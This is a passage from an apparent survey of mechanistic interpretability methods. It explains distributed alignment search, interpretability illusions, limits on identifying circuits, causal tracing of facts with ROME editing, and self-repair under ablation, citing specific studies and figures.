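Here b₀ is B's clean output and b₁ is its replacement. If B's effect carries over, the result is zero. Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the IOI circuit, in which S-Inhibition heads steer the Name Movers away from one of the names. When they changed an S-Inhibition head, a Name Mover's effect shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its usual magnitude across runs. A replication on 24 new prompts met their preset size criteria for all eight sentence templates. The usual assumption therefore held up well in this circuit. They still call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads is unresolved.

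### Learning which subspace to copy

Patching a whole activation copies everything in it, so if the activation carries both a name and a position, the patch changes both. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of an activation that carries one variable.

The researcher starts with a proposed algorithm. For the IOI task, the algorithm might work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name. The intermediate result is a variable with two values, so a single direction could hold it. Let h_b be the activation on a base input, h_s the activation on a source input, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

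h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v.

This gives the base activation the source's coordinate along v and leaves its components perpendicular to v unchanged. DAS runs many such patches and adjusts v by gradient descent until the outputs match what the algorithm would produce if its variable had the source's value. The model's weights stay frozen. For a variable that needs more than one dimension, DAS learns several mutually perpendicular directions.

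The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), here the share of patches that produce the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which supplies the theory behind it, treats an algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same consequences as changing the matching part of the network. The framework also covers erasure, ablation and steering. A high IIA supports the algorithm only for the patches the researcher tried.

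Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used DAS to find the position variable in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", with John as the giver in both. The correct ending for both is "Mary". But if a patch changes only the position signal, the Name Movers should attend to the wrong position and copy "John". A DAS direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) produced this error in 74.8% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, obtained an IIA of 70% at the same place.

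### A patch that works through an unused unit

Makelov and colleagues warn that a patch can also produce the predicted output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with x but isn't connected to the output, the second is connected to the output but is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

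We now patch from x = 3 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source's coordinate along v is 3/√2 and the base's is 1/√2. Multiplying the difference, √2, by v gives (1, 1, 0), and adding this to the hidden state changes it from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the input had been 3. The table compares this with patches along the individual units.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
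|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The diagonal patch leaves h₃ at 1. h₁, which does not affect the output, differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to h₂, which no input activates. The behaviour changes as expected from the copied information, which would normally be good evidence that the network uses the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

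This illusion can arise in the MLPs of transformers. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons and converts their activations into an output of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the output, although activity along them can still correlate with a property of the text. DAS can produce an illusory direction by combining such a "disconnected" direction with a "dormant" one, which affects the output but hardly varies between inputs. Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

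The main diagnostic splits the patched direction v into v_null, which lies in the directions that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and v_row, the remainder. If patching along v_row alone has much less effect than patching along v, the result depended on activity that can't normally reach the output. Two other checks are to compare how much v_null and v_row vary between inputs, and to patch the whole activation to see whether the component matters at all.

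The table gives their results for the IOI task. If the logit difference falls by 100%, the model gives the two names equal logits on average, and if it falls further, the wrong name gets the higher logit on average. For the residual stream, they defined v_row as the part that the Name Movers can read.

| Site in layer 8 | What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
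|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | v_row only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | v_row only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when reduced to v_row, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive, and the residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with it.

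Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction in it with a stronger effect than the original one. This seriously weakens the MLP result as evidence of something the MLP had learned.

### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their most specific objection is that h₃, the unit that clearly carries the signal in the three-unit network, would also fail the diagnostic. For h₃, v is (0, 0, 1) and v_row is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with v_row moves the output from 1 to 1.4, only 20% of the full effect.

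This figure depends on leaving v_row at its reduced length. If v_row is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' own code, the patch moves the output to 3 and h₃ passes the diagnostic. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic shows that it gets smaller.) The illusory direction also passes, because the output is a single number, so only one line in the hidden space affects it and both directions have the same rescaled v_row. The diagnostic therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the example that motivates it, though it can still be informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

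Wu and colleagues also argue that a faithful representation need not avoid directions that later weights ignore, because activations vary with the inputs and some of that variation will be irrelevant downstream. They add that x can be written as x − x + x, so the toy network could be seen as copying its input in two ways, with one cancelled out. Makelov and colleagues had conceded part of this by noting that, if the hidden space is rotated, the illusory direction takes over the role of h₃. But they reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and these do different jobs. They also find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain strong signals that happen to cancel.

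The two groups also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Wu and colleagues think an IIA of 4% in the MLP means that nothing was found. They note that if a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves while the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% fall in the logit difference substantial because circuits often spread a signal over several components, and three components with that effect would together change the answer.

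Makelov and colleagues also report illusory directions for factual recall, where the objection about evidence is stronger. They learned a direction for a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may simply produce one answer. The IOI directions don't have this weakness, because they tested those on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

On the IOI task, the two sides differ little in practice, since neither thinks that layer 8's MLP carries the position signal in the model's ordinary computation. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case of such a direction as evidence of latent causal structure. That is a reasonable claim about what a network can do under intervention, but showing that the network uses a signal also requires evidence from states it normally produces.

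### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, copying the DAS direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the entire activation, which contains that direction, reduced it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. It uses whole-state patching as its reference. This method copies the complete activation and involves no training, so any effect must come from information the network itself computed at that site.

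Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as each number in the activation changes. To a first approximation, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). For any complete set of directions at right angles to one another,

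Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)(dᵢ·Δ) = w·Δ.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that a single direction can have on one pair is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

and that direction lies halfway between the directions of w and Δ.

The three-unit network is linear, so these formulas hold exactly. When x goes from 1 to 3, Δ is (2, 0, 2), w is (0, 2, 1), and copying the whole state raises the output by 2. Copying only the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises it by 4.16. The output becomes 5.16, although the source input was only 3, and copying the remaining directions together would lower it by 2.16. The larger effect doesn't mean this direction isolates x better than h₃ does.

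DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so it tends to favour directions with large effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured these effects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, using two versions of each film review that differed in sentiment. The output was the log odds between words such as "terrible" and "great". Replacing one whole review with the other changes the log odds by T, the input's total effect. At the last activation before the output, patching the whole state also changes the log odds by exactly T, while DAS changed them by 2.98 T.

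Across fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, the median effect of DAS at this point ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T. Tanyel and Ayvaz then kept the same starting directions and changed only the objective, from cross-entropy to the squared distance from T. The effects of the trained directions were then a median of 3% away from T, so the excess over T came largely from the training objective.

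Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested pairs that changed only the number of the subject noun, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. They built these pairs because some of the number-agreement tasks had changed the noun itself as well as its number. In those tasks, the whole state could plausibly contain a second property that pushes the output the other way, and DAS could exceed T by isolating the intended property more cleanly.

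Earlier in the network, patching the whole state at one place usually has less effect than T, and the effect has to be measured. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state moved the output by 0.09 T, while DAS moved it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the later attention patterns at their unpatched values, the effect of DAS dropped to 0.09 T, so DAS had worked mainly by changing those patterns. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in input could reach.

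Here, too, the result depended on the training target. Training towards T still produced an excess at most sites, but training towards the whole-state effect at the same site brought the learned effect close to it. Some agreement is unavoidable when training optimizes for it, so the match doesn't validate the new direction. The match does show that a researcher can largely set the size of a learned effect by choosing the objective, so the size is poor evidence about the network.

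This also affects comparisons between methods. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating features, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute that lead to an excess at the same sites rather than to better sites. IIA can hide the excess because two methods that change every answer both score 100%, even if one shifts the log odds three times as far as the other. A single direction is enough to produce the excess, without the unrestricted, non-linear maps that can make this kind of analysis vacuous.

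### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect beside a whole-state effect, in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer. Use the larger effect as the reference, with a confidence interval.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference. If the multiple is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
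3. If the whole-state effect is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also freeze attention in every case to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training.

In Makelov and colleagues' MLP result, patching the DAS direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole activation had a slightly negative effect, so step 3 of the check clearly applies. The check is less useful on the three-unit network, where patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. The ratio is one, so the check doesn't flag a problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz state that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the patched direction is the direction of the variable.

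A whole-state effect of zero isn't conclusive either. The reference combines at most two regions and copies only the last token of each, so it would miss information that matters only when three regions change together. Step 3 therefore removes evidence that the network uses a site, but doesn't prove that the site is unused.

### Activations outside their normal range

Many of these difficulties arise because a patch can create an activation that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues (2026), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz discuss, show that causal interventions can push activations outside the network's normal range. They distinguish harmless shifts, which are in directions that don't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

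The three-unit network contains both kinds. Patching h₁ gives the state (3, 0, 1), which no input can produce because h₁ and h₃ are always equal, but the output doesn't change. No input can produce (2, 1, 1) either, and in that state the output changes through h₂, which is normally inactive. Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 3), which is also impossible, but here the patch changes the output through the unit that really carries x. An abnormal activation is therefore a reason to investigate a result but isn't enough to reject it.

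In language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites where DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. They consider this the behavioural signature of a pernicious departure. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, and freezing attention removed about three quarters of the total effect. Checking the size of the activations might miss such cases, because a patch along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole activation does.

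Whole-state patching has a milder version of the same problem. Each activation it inserts comes from a real run, but the patched run combines activations from two inputs. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, copying the whole states at the adjective and the verb in two of the later layers moved the output by about 120% of T, which is more than replacing the entire input did.

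## Mathematical limits on identifying one internal mechanism

A high IIA is weak evidence for a proposed algorithm if other algorithms, or the same algorithm placed elsewhere in the network, would score just as well. Whether such alternatives exist is partly a mathematical question.

### When an algorithm describes a network

Suppose a network receives four vectors and has to answer whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. One algorithm computes each equality separately and then compares the results. Another computes only the left equality and does the rest in one step. Both give the same answer to every input, so a researcher cannot tell from the network's behaviour which one it uses and has to intervene on its intermediate values. Causal abstraction provides the rules for doing this, and Geiger and colleagues present it as a protection against "just-so" stories,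 plausible accounts with no connection to a model's internal workings.

Let V be a variable in the algorithm, such as the truth of "x₁ equals x₂". The researcher chooses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, and assigns some of those numbers to V. To give V the value it has on a source input, the researcher copies V's numbers into the list for the base input and then reverses the map:

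h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with V's numbers taken from φ(h_source)).

The algorithm describes the network if, after every such swap, the network gives the answer that the algorithm gives when V has its source value. If φ changes nothing, the swap exchanges whole neurons. In DAS, φ is a rotation, so V occupies a set of directions. The definition also allows more complex choices of φ.

### What unrestricted maps can match

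Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task describes every network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
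3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are mild for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts produce different activations, which supports the second. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, but in practice language models seem able to produce almost any token.

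The IOI task can illustrate the proof. Let V record whether the giver was named first or second. The network can reach only countably many activations, and the real numbers are uncountable, so each activation can have its own numerical code. Let φ rewrite each activation as a list of numbers, each of which identifies the whole activation and therefore the sentence. V's value can then be looked up from V's number alone.

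A swap now produces a list in which V's number identifies the source sentence and the spare number identifies the base sentence. No real input produces such a mixed list, so φ⁻¹ can still map it to any activation. Since the list identifies both sentences, it determines the algorithm's answer, say "John". By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output "John". There are uncountably many such activations, so φ⁻¹ can map each mixed list to one not already taken. Repeating this for all mixed lists and all layers gives a perfect match. When nothing is swapped, the network gives its usual answer, which is why the proof needs the fifth assumption.

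The map is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network works. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. They prove that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

### Matches in untrained networks

To see what can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues built φ from a reversible neural network whose size they could vary. They first tried the equality task on a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, IIA for both of the algorithms described above fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The difference between layers, which looks like evidence of where the network holds the equalities, therefore depended on the choice of map. Even when the network being studied was untrained, the most complex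 map reached an IIA of over 80% on this yes-or-no task.

None of the maps could match an algorithm that only copies x₁ and leaves all the computation to the last step. The result stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small, because x₁ did seem to be encoded in the activations.

The experiments on the indirect object identification (IOI) task patched the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, but non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models because they fail its fifth assumption. But swapping values between two different sentences creates a mixed list of values, and the map can attach the right answer to that list however badly the model performs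 on its own.

The complexity of the map is more informative than the score. In Pythia-410m, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Simple maps therefore began to work as the model learned the task, as we would expect if training had put the variable there in an accessible form.

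The complex maps worked on new sentences, but their IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training data. A map that had found a general signal for the order of the names should work regardless of which names are used.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps can miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, unrestricted maps can match anything, and researchers have no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow in between. The same dispute arose over probes, where description length at least gave researchers a way to penalize complexity. They could penalize the complexity of the map φ in a similar way, but they would still have to decide how much is too much.

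### Many explanations of one small network

Even very simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this with logic gates, such as

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

or

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then listed the logic gates that each neuron in a circuit could be computing, given its activations. The circuits averaged 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

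They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and trying to assign their gates to sets of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm, without using any rotation or non-linear map.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

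These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so two circuits that differ by only one connection can count separately. But this counting rule doesn't explain why the XOR network also matched two different algorithms perfectly.

It is unclear how far this extends to language models. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four, and a language model has to learn far more tasks than that. On the other hand, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, so this result is also about a tiny network, although it was attached to a bigger one.

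### Too little evidence or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is underspecification, where the available data are too limited to choose between them. It mainly affects probes and SAEs. Jayabahu's truth probes trained only on ally conversations are an extreme case.

In overdetermination, the network actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once. Either alone would have destroyed the house, so removing one would not have saved it, although both were causes. Backup heads can hide a Name Mover head's contribution in the same way. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation, circuit searches and patching.

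*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation to address underspecification, and asking richer causal questions to address overdetermination.

### Allowing only linear maps

Restricting φ to rotations blocks the lookup-table proof, and in Pythia-410m rotations tracked the model's actual ability much better than complex maps did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they acknowledge that they can't justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. The restriction also doesn't help with the XOR network, where the maps were already simpler than rotations.

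It would help to have an independent reason to expect linear signals. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for one in the architecture. A transformer's final step is linear, and so is the step by which an attention head copies information from one position to another. Suppose one of these steps reads a feature f from the activation h(c) in context c, using a fixed direction w:

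o(c) = w·h(c).

If two contexts have the same value of f, the output must be the same, so

w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0.

The two contexts may differ in any direction perpendicular to w, but any information about f that this step uses must lie along w in both. Saurez and colleagues conclude that such a feature occupies the same subspace in every context.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to features that a linear step can read, and most of the dispute is about which features those are. A transformer's MLPs combine their inputs non-linearly, as does the part of attention that computes how much weight each position gets. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used non-linearly may not follow the rule.

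They also replaced the linear final step of a two-layer transformer with an MLP and trained the model on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. That is still far above chance, but the gap shows that a transformer needn't arrange its answers linearly if nothing downstream requires it. In some runs a linear arrangement appeared anyway. The experiment supports the argument for the last layer, where an ordinary language model has a linear step, but a signal in the middle layers may be used only by non-linear components.

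They also tested decoding in LLaMA3-8B, using the activation for a word such as "France" as a direction to classify phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head, they correctly classified 83% of phrases among five countries, but only 52% of emotional sentences among six emotions. Stable directions evidently exist for some concepts, though picking the best head inflates the accuracy, and these experiments don't test whether the model uses those directions.

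### Asking richer questions

In an OR circuit with two units, a and b, the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If both units copy the same input x, which is 0 or 1, each gives the right output without the other. By the usual test for circuits, "a carries x" and "b carries x" are therefore both perfect explanations.

We can distinguish these explanations by running the network with x = 1 and replacing only a's value with its value from a run with x = 0. If a alone carried x, the output would become 0, but it stays at 1 because of b. The same test on b rules out b alone carrying x, which leaves the explanation that either unit is enough.

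*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts this in general terms. An explanation e is a simplified model that answers questions q about the network, and its error is

L(e) = E_q[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where D measures how far apart the answers are and E_q averages over the chosen questions. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If the questions are swaps and D counts wrong predictions, IIA is 1 − L. When at least one explanation is perfect, dropping questions can only leave more perfect explanations or the same number, and so can admitting new candidates.

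*Representation in large language models* treats redundancy as a practical complication and concludes that interpretability faces no barrier in principle. The two-unit example fits that view. The XOR result supports it less, because the 159 assignments had already passed every swap they were tested on. Richer tests also require much more computation, since a model with n components has 2ⁿ sets of components to patch, and nobody knows in advance which sets would distinguish the remaining explanations.

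### Settling for a useful model

A third reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours this view, provided researchers report every explanation that fits.

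Rival explanations of a network may agree only on the cases tested so far. In the two-unit network, a monitor that reads *a* works perfectly until something changes *a* but not *b*. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in the intended use. It cites probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed.

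A useful model of the mechanism may be enough for a monitoring system if the system's builders test the model under the conditions where it will be used, but it can't establish where a signal is. If two perfect explanations put a variable in different neurons, a researcher can claim only what the explanations have in common.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to sort claims into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. They illustrate the levels with refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

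| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new attacks |
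| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Probes provide evidence of association, while ablation, patching and steering test the effects of intervening on the model. A steering vector that reliably produces refusals can therefore be used to control refusal, but this doesn't show that the model has a refusal variable and computes with it, because the vector may mix several concepts or work by a route the model doesn't normally take.

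Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network twice, changing one activation the second time, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. Claims about concepts still face the identification problem. To find out what the model would have done "had it recognised the request as harmful", a researcher has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

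A pilot study of 50 papers compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study judged a claim's strength largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Some researchers use these verbs loosely, so the claims counted are only possible overstatements.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

An intervention can still support a claim about a mechanism if certain assumptions hold. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour being studied. Finding a large patching effect does not test any of these assumptions. Claims about SAE features also assume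 that the SAE has found the model's own features and that these do not break down into simpler ones. Lin and Liu cite experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and features of the larger SAE could be broken down into combinations of the smaller one's.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them in part. Five papers treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. Three did so partially. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, kept the score separate from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

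In a larger audit of 30 papers, neither of the two coders recorded a dedicated section, again, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for the assumptions, depending on how disagreements were resolved. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether the body of a paper contains such a section, so the zero out of 30 is much weaker evidence than Lin and Liu suggest. The coders also agreed poorly about how much papers disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

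Lin and Liu propose that researchers state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. They concede that this could turn into boilerplate, and stating an assumption doesn't make it true. But it would give readers specific assumptions to check. For a circuit found on the IOI task, researchers would have to state the assumption that no other pathway can perform the task, and the backup heads would be direct evidence against it.

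## Whether the signal has a location

The claim that a signal is in a particular component can mean that the component is enough to produce an effect, that it is necessary for the effect, or that it is the only such component. A component can be enough without being necessary, as in the OR circuit, or necessary without being enough, as in the AND circuit. It can also be both without being the only one. If A passes a signal to B and B passes it to C, restoring any of the three restores the effect, and breaking any of them destroys it. An experiment on B alone could therefore suggest that the signal is located in B.

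### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known location claim about language models comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise to corrupt the input. They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which lowered the probability of "Seattle", and then restored one clean activation at a time. The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the right answer, and an activation's indirect effect is how much that probability rises when the activation is restored.

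Over 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also worked, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLPs and the attention parts separately. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They also restored activations while freezing the MLPs at that token in their noisy state. The lowest layers lost their effect, while the effects of higher layers hardly changed. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. The early activations had therefore affected the output through the MLPs in the middle layers.

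Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They supported this with ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs a new fact about a chosen subject. Edits generalised best to rephrased prompts when they targeted the last subject token and a middle layer, especially the 18th. They took this as confirmation that the middle-layer MLPs store the facts.

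Tracing alone shows that one activation is enough to recover part of the effect, but not that the model needs that activation. The noise may also exaggerate the peak, since Zhang and Nanda barely saw one in the same model when they replaced words instead of adding noise. Still, the average pattern is repeatable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early and late sites in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. Its results from disabling MLPs also pointed to the early site. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong early effect for attention too, but freezing attention at the last subject token left the curve unchanged.

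The location is less stable for individual facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. These few examples illustrate how an average over many facts can have a clear peak even if no single fact has a fixed layer.

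### Whether successful editing confirms a location

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, editing that layer should be the best way to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of the nine layers and calculated

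rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit.

At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits at that layer were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

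These figures make the case look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Scores therefore varied little between facts, which left little for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the gap between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset and GPT-2 XL. Across four editing methods and five versions of the problem, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

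The five versions included erasing a fact and strengthening it. The closest to causal tracing was Fact Forcing, in which the editor adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and changes the weights until the model gives the true answer despite the noise. Tracing helped predict how well fine-tuning worked in this version, but it explained only about 3% more of the variance. Always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

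Hase and colleagues think that tracing shows where a model's activations carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change of weights can alter the output, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at layer 6 may override what layer 18 contributes. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers.

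The result therefore refutes the use of tracing to choose a layer to edit, but not the measured effects of restoring activations. It also weakens the original claim about location, because if edits succeed at almost any layer, a successful edit at the traced layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there. The evidence about token position is stronger, since ROME works best on average at the last subject token, where tracing also found the early site.

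A direct test of localisation needs a model in which researchers already know where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another is circular, because agreement doesn't show that either is right. Before the model sees the data, its testbed fixes which parameters will store the knowledge.

### Why a weak ablation result does not prove absence

If ablating a component changes little, the component may be unimportant, or self-repair may have hidden the loss.

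McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers recompute. On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output.

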